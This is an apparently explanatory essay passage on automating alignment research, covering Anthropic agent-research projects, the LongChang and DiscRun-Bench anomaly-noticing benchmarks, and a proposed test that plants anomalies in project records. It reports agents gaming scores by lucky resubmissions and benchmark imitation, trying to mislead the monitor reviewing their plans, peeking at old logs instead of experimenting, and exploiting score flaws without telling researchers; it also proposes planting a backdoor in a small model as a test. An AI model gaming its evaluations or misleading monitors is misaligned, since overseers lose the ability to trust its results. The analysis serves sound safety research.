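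The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
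| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
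| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Chen and colleagues combined the results from the three benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed and takes the cube root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to get a positive score.

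For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some of these hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. The one for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection. But the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another.

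This success depended on having several benchmarks. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues used only one benchmark to score agents working on prompt injection. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but in tests on two others, it closed 2% on one and made the model worse on the other.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison was again uneven, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This result is better evidence than the direct comparison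 that agents need little help choosing a method once they have a good score to aim at. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and did far worse.

The last experiment used a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The comparison probably favors Sonnet 5, because it was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score, while Anthropic trains its released models for many other things.

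### Ten passes that add up to a warning

Each winning method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, math and instruction following. Anthropic writes that the agents found fixes for all ten failures without degrading capabilities. But in an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The test had only 200 prompts, so each drop was small enough to be noise, and each method passed. But all ten scores fell, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if rises and drops were equally likely and independent. The scores are not fully independent, because every method was tested on the same prompts and several started from the same untrained model. Still, the pattern suggests that the training did reduce capability. Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse in capability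 but does not establish that it is unchanged.

### Who set the questions and who noticed the problems

People chose the research question in both projects. Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. They briefed each agent on which behavior to fix, which benchmarks counted, how the untrained model scored on each, and what would probably improve the score.

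People also defined success, which required anticipating that a method could score well while making the model less helpful. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues scored methods on ten safety problems together and rejected any that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points but was rejected for this reason. The best submission that passed got about 22.

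Within these limits, the agents did some of the work needed to investigate an anomaly. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents with no fixed workflow tested an idea with quick experiments that used little compute before running full training. They also argue that an agent can read the training logs after a failure, find that a bad setting caused it, and try again. A search based only on scores would have dropped the idea.

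The agents' expectations were less useful. In the August project, an agent had to describe each method and the reasoning behind it in a short paper before training, and could not change the paper afterward. In one paper, the agent predicted that the training would carry over to unseen questions. But agents did not have to predict a score, so a result could be disappointing without contradicting a specific prediction. Adding one number per benchmark would have taken an agent almost no effort and given Chen and colleagues about 1,600 predictions to compare with the results.

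The agents noticed anomalies in the measurements that nobody had asked about. The April agents found flaws in the data that the researchers had missed. In August, some agents realized that the scores varied by chance, and one called resubmitting an unchanged model "just a lottery". The researchers would have wanted to know about these anomalies, but the agents used them to get higher scores.

Neither report describes an agent warning the researchers about a flaw in the score, and neither counts observations outside the assignment. In the closest example, an agent noted in the shared survey of earlier research that changing a small model's behavior leaves little margin on the capability tests, and suggested a remedy. But those tests were part of its assignment. The logs, which Wen and colleagues value as a record of failed attempts, may contain other observations, but someone would have to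 search them to find out.

The most interesting anomaly in the August results came from the researchers' own analysis. They ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods for reducing deception, chosen from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top had therefore brought little or no benefit on an independent test. Chen and colleagues present this as an open question, since they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The agents could not have raised it, because they never saw the audits.

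People also discovered the cheating in April after it had happened, but by August they knew some of what to look for. Agents now had to submit a trained model instead of predictions, so they could no longer cheat by changing one answer at a time. Claude models then read the records of all 1,601 attempts, using a list of ten kinds of cheating plus a category for anything else. They found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In 10, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

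The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. But Opus 4.8 also confirmed each case, so it could share the agents' blind spots. Planting known cheats in the records would show how many the monitor misses.

### How much alignment research can be scored

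Both teams conclude that agents can already do useful research when success is measurable. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. Anthropic suggests that agents may not need a good researcher's sense of which ideas will work if they can test enough ideas.

Anthropic also hopes to make more research scorable. If agents found a way that worked across many subjects to train strong models with weak supervision, developers could use it to train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. Chen and colleagues propose a more direct approach, a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into an evaluation.

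How far this can go depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it:

- **Number-go-up** research succeeds if a clear measurement improves.
- **Normal science** has no single score, but people can check it against experiments, new predictions or mathematics.
- **Conceptual research** has to be judged mainly by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or the forecasting of distant events.

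The three kinds of work differ in how people check them, not in how much imagination they take. Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Alignment research includes all three. Reducing sycophancy and improving weak supervision are among his examples of number-go-up work, so both Anthropic projects belong there. The discovery that training on insecure code makes a model hostile is one of his examples of normal science. Overall safety strategies and theories of what an agent is are conceptual.

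Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because scientists have a good record of evaluating such work and experiments on AI models are quick to run. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts often continue to disagree, but he thinks automated experiments could help there too. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

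Following up an anomaly is usually normal science, but it sometimes becomes conceptual work. An agent that finds an odd result has no score for whether the result matters, though it can often design an experiment to find out. The two Anthropic projects therefore provide only indirect evidence about how well agents would follow up anomalies.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), came out between the two Anthropic projects. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors. One is deciding how much a test result reveals about a model's behavior in the real world. Another is combining many results into an estimate of whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

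Bowkis and colleagues argue that, on such tasks, agents will make mistakes that nobody catches, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. And when agents produce a lot of research, reviewers have less time for each piece.

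Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 59,000 (3¹⁰ to 1). Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 5%, nearly 3,000 times as high.

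In most sciences, later work exposes this kind of mistake. Physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, for decades before giving it up. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

In online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that people who know some AI-written research is unreliable will give all of it less weight, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is probably true when errors are scattered, but giving all the research less weight is a poor way to correct an error that the papers share. If the developer in the example counted the ten papers as only five, the estimated danger would be 1 in 244, still about twelve times too low.

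The Anthropic projects offer some support to each side. The April agents' tricks and the failed single-benchmark run show how easily a score can fail to reflect what researchers care about. But the researchers discovered both problems, the second just by trying the method on other benchmarks. When people can score work in several ways, they can catch many errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about work that nobody can score, and experiments that catch an agent's mistakes can't show how many go uncaught in such work. Anthropic's plan to train agents to judge vaguer work has the same problem, because a developer can check that the training succeeds on tasks with known answers but has to assume that it carries over to the rest.

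Another objection raised in online discussion, which applies to both sides, is that people planning automated alignment research have given too little thought to how researchers formulate problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced mortgage investments with careful mathematics, but they had estimated the risks from years in which house prices only rose. Better calculations with the same data would not have helped. Similarly, some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. Engineers had been asking whether the automation met its specification. Researchers from another field, who studied how pilots use machines, asked whether pilots understood what it was doing.

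Bowkis and colleagues do mention choosing research directions as another task that people judge badly, but only in a footnote. The objection is stronger against treating the Anthropic projects as a model for alignment research in general. The August agents proposed 221 methods for reducing sycophancy, but their assignment did not include asking whether the benchmarks measured the kind of sycophancy that matters. Even the proposed tool for building new evaluations needs a few examples of a failure, so somebody must already have noticed the failure.

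## Testing whether an agent notices and follows up anomalies

Neither Anthropic project counted what its agents noticed outside their assignments. To count this, researchers have to know where the anomalies are and not tell the agent that there are any. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated worlds in which one law of physics is wrong.

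### Worlds with altered physics

The LongChang benchmark puts a model in a virtual glass room with a few colored balls and boxes. The model can push, throw, hold and release objects, build tools such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, or wait and watch. It has up to 100 turns and receives the objects' positions and movements as numbers. The instructions tell it to explore freely and report what it learns, and then list the available actions.

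One of the 15 worlds follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one world, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, balls swap colors when they touch, and in another, every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both upward. Yang and colleagues count a discovery only if the model's report identifies the whole law, including which objects it affects and when, and if the recorded experiments support everything the report claims. The report may include only explanations the model had already written in its notes, so the model can't add a theory in hindsight.

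Of the twelve models tested, GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered worlds, and the other eleven made none. The percentages imply three runs per world, or 42 runs per model, so GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries.

In one world, a hidden force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. The red ball therefore comes to rest after a push and later starts moving again by itself. GPT-6-Astra saw the ball restart while holding the blue ball and preparing to test a collision. It postponed the collision, measured the delay, and pushed the blue ball to see whether that would also stop the red one. The red ball stopped, and the model worked out the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its planned tests.

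Even GPT-6-Astra discovered this law in only one of three runs. Across all the altered worlds, its evidence supported its claims in 41 of 42 reports, but only 8 reports identified the whole law. In a world where red balls attract one another, for example, it showed that the two balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether it affected other red balls. LongChang counts this as a failure, although a supervisor would be glad to receive such a report. A model that scores zero may therefore still have noticed an anomaly, and LongChang has no separate score for noticing.

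GPT-6-Astra could also design a good test of rival explanations. In the color-swapping world, a red ball and a blue ball had changed colors in one collision and changed back in a second. Either the balls were trading colors, or each flipped between red and blue whenever it collided, whatever the other ball's color. The model made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

### How firm the LongChang results are

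GPT-6-Astra's lead depends almost entirely on the requirement that the evidence support the report. Claude-Opus-5 identified the law in 7 of its 42 runs, one fewer than GPT-6-Astra, but the judge did not accept the evidence in any of Claude-Opus-5's reports. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, is an OpenAI model, and it accepted the evidence most often for the two OpenAI models tested, at 98% for GPT-6-Astra and 38% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The next highest rate was 19%.

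The judge may favor reports that resemble its own writing. Its verdicts may also have been right. Claude-Opus-5 explored for 86 turns on average, compared with 39 for GPT-6-Astra, so it had more to make claims about, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a report. Yang and colleagues used no human raters, but a physicist could probably resolve much of this uncertainty by reading Claude-Opus-5's seven correct reports.

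Yang and colleagues also tested whether guidance helps. They told GPT-6-Astra to look for laws beyond ordinary physics, warned it that there might be none, and gave it a clue about the particular world. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs). If the guidance had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 30 times in 100. Two other sets of 42 unguided runs produced 7 and 6 discoveries, and comparing the guided runs with all 126 unguided ones lowers that chance to roughly 10 in 100. The guidance probably helped, but the evidence is weak and doesn't show whether the instruction, the warning or the clue made the difference.

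Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help. GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions unresolved, much like the research agents that finished with half their money unspent. Tools may matter more, since it made 7 discoveries when it could build tools and only 2 when it could not. It made no discoveries in three harder worlds, which a model designed by modifying or combining earlier worlds. In one of these, the northward force stays off while the blue ball is inside a gray square. GPT-6-Astra saw the red ball move north but never connected this with the blue ball's position.

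In the world with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports (36.1%) for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without enough support. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a gray tile had less friction because a ball traveled farther on it after equal pushes. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

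None of the rejected reports came from GPT-6-Astra, but it explored the ordinary world only three times. A model that raised a false alarm in half its runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three. Altered physics is also much more common in this test than anomalies are in real research. A model that reported it everywhere would be right in 14 of the 15 worlds, whereas most results in a real project are ordinary.

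### Whether anyone asked

A model may miss a problem because it can't recognize it, or because nothing prompted it to look. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman try to separate these causes with DiscRun-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent prepares raw data for analysis. The ten datasets include river flows, business loans and stock prices. Each contains hazards that can spoil a result without causing an error message, such as figures in the wrong units or a list of companies that leaves out those that have dropped off the market index. Only some versions of a task name a hazard in the instructions. The agent gets separate scores for getting the data right and for warning the user about the hazards.

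Chen and Arifuzzaman tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on its own and in a scaffold that had it plan before it started and review its answer afterward. With the scaffold, the share of hazards it flagged rose from 0.74 to 0.90 across tasks that named the hazard and tasks that didn't. For hazards that the instructions did not name, the share rose from 0.57 to 0.74, so the scaffold recovered about two-fifths of those the model had been missing. This suggests that the model missed some hazards because it had not been asked to plan and review.

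Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of the improvement in the overall task score to the planning stage and only 6% to reviewing and retrying. An agent may therefore gain more from asking what could be wrong with its data before it starts than from criticizing its finished work.

Some of the improvement may have come from formatting rather than better noticing. In 15% of its runs without the scaffold, Haiku wrapped an acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting that the grading program could not read, but the scaffold's more tolerant program could. Chen and Arifuzzaman could not recalculate the flagging rate with the formatting repaired. The scaffold also did not help two weaker models from other companies.

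A larger gap is that DiscRun-Bench does not report false alarms. It detects warnings by searching the answer for keywords, so an agent that attached every possible warning to every answer could get full marks for flagging.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of hazard. Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 together missed only 1 of 38 problems with units, but they missed 36 of 37 cases in which the documentation supplied with the data described the wrong format. Perhaps they checked the units but didn't check the documentation against the data. An alignment researcher faces the same hazard when the notes for an evaluation describe a test that its code no longer performs.

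### A test for alignment research

A team could adapt these methods to alignment work by planting anomalies in the records of its own projects. For example, it could collect 80 sets of training logs and evaluation results, plant an anomaly in 40 and leave the other 40 unchanged. It could then give the agent an unrelated task, such as recommending which of two versions of a model would use less computing power. Like the students who missed the gorilla in their data, the agent could finish this task without looking at the anomaly.

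The planted anomalies should include both artifacts and real effects. If they were all artifacts, an agent that always blamed the code would get a perfect score for checking. The team could plant an artifact by altering the grading code to mark any answer above a certain length as safe. For a real effect, it could train a small model to write worse code whenever the user claims to be a safety auditor, and let the agent run that model itself.

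The team would score three steps separately:

| Step | What the agent has to do | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mention the anomaly in its notes or report without being asked | All planted anomalies |
| Checking | Run a test that could tell an artifact from a real effect, and draw the right conclusion | Anomalies it noticed |
| Follow-up | Correct the results that an artifact spoiled, or design an experiment that separates two explanations of a real effect | Anomalies it checked correctly |

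A single score wouldn't show where an agent fails. Suppose two agents each follow up 9 of the 40 anomalies. The first noticed 30 but checked only 12 correctly, while the second noticed 10 and checked all of them correctly. The team should give the first agent better ways to test its suspicions and the second a reason to look around more. Researchers have found that agents often ignore evidence they have gathered, so a test that measured only noticing would overstate how well they handle anomalies.

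Evaluators can pair each set of records with three versions of the instructions: one that gives only the task, one that also asks the agent to report anything unexpected, and one that describes the anomaly. If an agent does much better with the general request than with the task alone, it mostly needed to be asked. An agent that fails even with the description can't handle the anomaly at all. Each version should go to a fresh copy of the agent, because a copy that has already seen the description would know what to look for.

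The anomalies should also vary in kind and size. For instance, the team could make a refusal rate differ from its expected value by 1, 5 or 20 percentage points and find the smallest difference the agent notices. The team should report results for each kind separately. An average over DiscRun-Bench's unit problems and documentation mismatches would look moderate, even though the models caught nearly all of one kind and almost none of the other.

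The 40 untouched sets may contain anomalies that nobody knows about, so a person should look into each apparent false alarm before counting it against the agent. The agent may have found an unknown bug in the team's old results, which is what the team wants it to do. When GPT-6 Astra disagreed with physicists' solutions, the physicists turned out to be wrong in several cases.

### Counting false alarms

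Suppose the agent notices 30 of the 40 planted anomalies and reports an anomaly in 8 of the 40 untouched sets, and people confirm that all 8 are false alarms. Its hit rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Psychologists combine these two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 75% it is 0.67, and for 20% it is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.5. An agent that reported anomalies at random would score 0. With only 40 sets of each kind, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1.

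The d′ score measures how well an agent can detect anomalies separately from how willing it is to report them. If the same agent became more cautious and reported only half of the anomalies, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 6.5%, but its d′ would stay the same.

A respectable d′ can still produce mostly false alarms, because anomalies are rarer in real work than in the test. If 2% of real results are anomalous, then 1,000 results contain 20 anomalies and 980 ordinary results. An agent with a d′ of 1.5 would do about this well at three levels of caution:

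| Share of anomalies it reports | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 196 | 7% |
| 50% | 10 | 63 | 14% |
| 25% | 5 | 14 | 26% |

More caution makes each alarm more likely to be genuine, but at the strictest level the agent misses 15 of the 20 anomalies. It would be better to let the agent raise more alarms and then check them. Suppose it recalculates each odd figure from the raw data, and this confirms 90% of the genuine anomalies and 10% of the false alarms. The 211 alarms at the least cautious level would shrink to about 33, of which 13 or 14 (about 41%) would be genuine. The check would wrongly discard only one or two genuine anomalies.

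At a hit rate of 75%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.5% for half of the unchecked alarms to be genuine. Forty clean sets are too few to measure a rate that low. An agent would have to process about 200 clean sets without a false alarm before the team could be confident that its rate was below 1.5%. A good test therefore needs many more clean sets than planted anomalies, which is the opposite of LongChang's design.

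### Discoveries that models have already read about

Famous anomalies would make poor test material here too, because current models have learned how they turned out. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead strips landmark discoveries of their technical vocabulary and presents them as puzzles, so that a model has to work out the solution and not just recall a name. A model may still recognize a famous puzzle by its structure. More importantly for anomalies, presenting a discovery as a puzzle reveals that there is something to explain.

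A more thorough solution is to train a model only on texts written before the discovery. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model whose knowledge stopped in 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have since built historical models, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes their results. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on texts from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. It once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

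Hla chose the observations for the model, so his experiment tested whether the model could explain an anomaly, not whether it would notice one. To test noticing, an experimenter would have to mix observations of the photoelectric effect with many ordinary results and give the model some other task.

These models are also very weak by the standards of 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They gave their historical models examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. All of the correct answers were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. The models are weak partly because their training text comes from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software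 reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. If a model this limited misses an anomaly, that is weak evidence that a leading model with the same knowledge would miss it too.

Later information also leaks into talkie, including facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Some documents are misdated, and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern scanning software is more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it can insert modern facts into old text. They also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which further shaped its behavior. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that avoids this last problem because its makers took the example answers for conversational training directly from historical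 documents.

Historical models may be more useful for measuring what was surprising at the time. Levine and colleagues gave talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the text was under the model. Surprise was higher for events after 1930, rising especially in the 1950s and 1960s before leveling off. A similar measurement could help show whether a result was unexpected when scientists first reported it or seemed odd only in hindsight. It would need controls, because a description may score as surprising merely because it contains a new word, such as "transistor".

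Invented anomalies are more practical for testing current agents because no model has been trained on them. A team could invent a world where a red ball drifts north ten seconds after the last push, or add a bug to its own logs. The team should keep these anomalies out of public papers and code, where later models could learn them.

### Tests that agents recognize or exploit

An agent can also find the answer in files it can access during the test. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, ran AI scientists in simulated worlds with hidden rules. When the agents could see old logs or shared working folders, they sometimes tried to inspect earlier attempts instead of discovering the rules by experiment. A team that plants anomalies should therefore remove the scripts that created them and any unaltered copies of the logs. It should also check that the dates on the altered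 files match the rest.

ARIA reported the best of three runs per world for one of its benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it hides how reliably the model does it. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries in 42 runs (16.7%), with three runs in each of 14 altered worlds. Best-of-three scoring would have counted these as success in 3 to 7 of the worlds, or 21 to 50%. The per-run rate is more useful to a team that runs each project once.

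Even with no leaks, an agent may suspect that it is being tested, which could distort the result in either direction. It might search the logs for a trick and find more anomalies than it would in ordinary work. Or it might notice something odd and dismiss it as part of the setup, as the models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests dismissed signs that they had reached the real internet. A glass room full of colored balls looks like a puzzle, so LongChang may be especially likely to make an agent search for a trick.

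Real project records are harder to recognize as a test if the planted anomaly fits in with the rest of the data. The team can check whether it does by asking a separate copy of the model which files someone has altered, and why it thinks so. If the copy points to the anomaly itself, the team has learned only that the anomaly is noticeable. If it points to clumsy editing, such as numbers rounded differently from the rest, the team should repair the file. The team could also plant an occasional anomaly in a live project, as long as a person knows about it and removes it before anyone uses the results.

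If developers train an agent on such tests and reward it for every anomaly it reports, with no penalty for false alarms, it will learn to report one every time. Penalizing false alarms helps, but the share of training records that contain anomalies also matters. Suppose half of them do, and the agent learns to estimate probabilities accurately on those records. When it assigns a 90% probability to an anomaly, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 2% of results in real work are anomalous, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. Developers should train the agent on a realistic share of anomalies or correct its probabilities afterward.

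The agent may also invent evidence. LongChang guards against this by making the model cite the turn in which it made each observation, so the judge can compare the observation with the stored record. A research scaffold could require every anomaly report to cite the relevant log lines and include a command that recalculates the odd figure from files the agent can't change. Ordinary software could then reject any report whose figure didn't match, but it couldn't catch an agent that searched thousands of accurate figures for a harmless coincidence and reported it as a discovery. To detect that, the team would have to keep giving the agent clean records after training and check whether its false-alarm rate rises.
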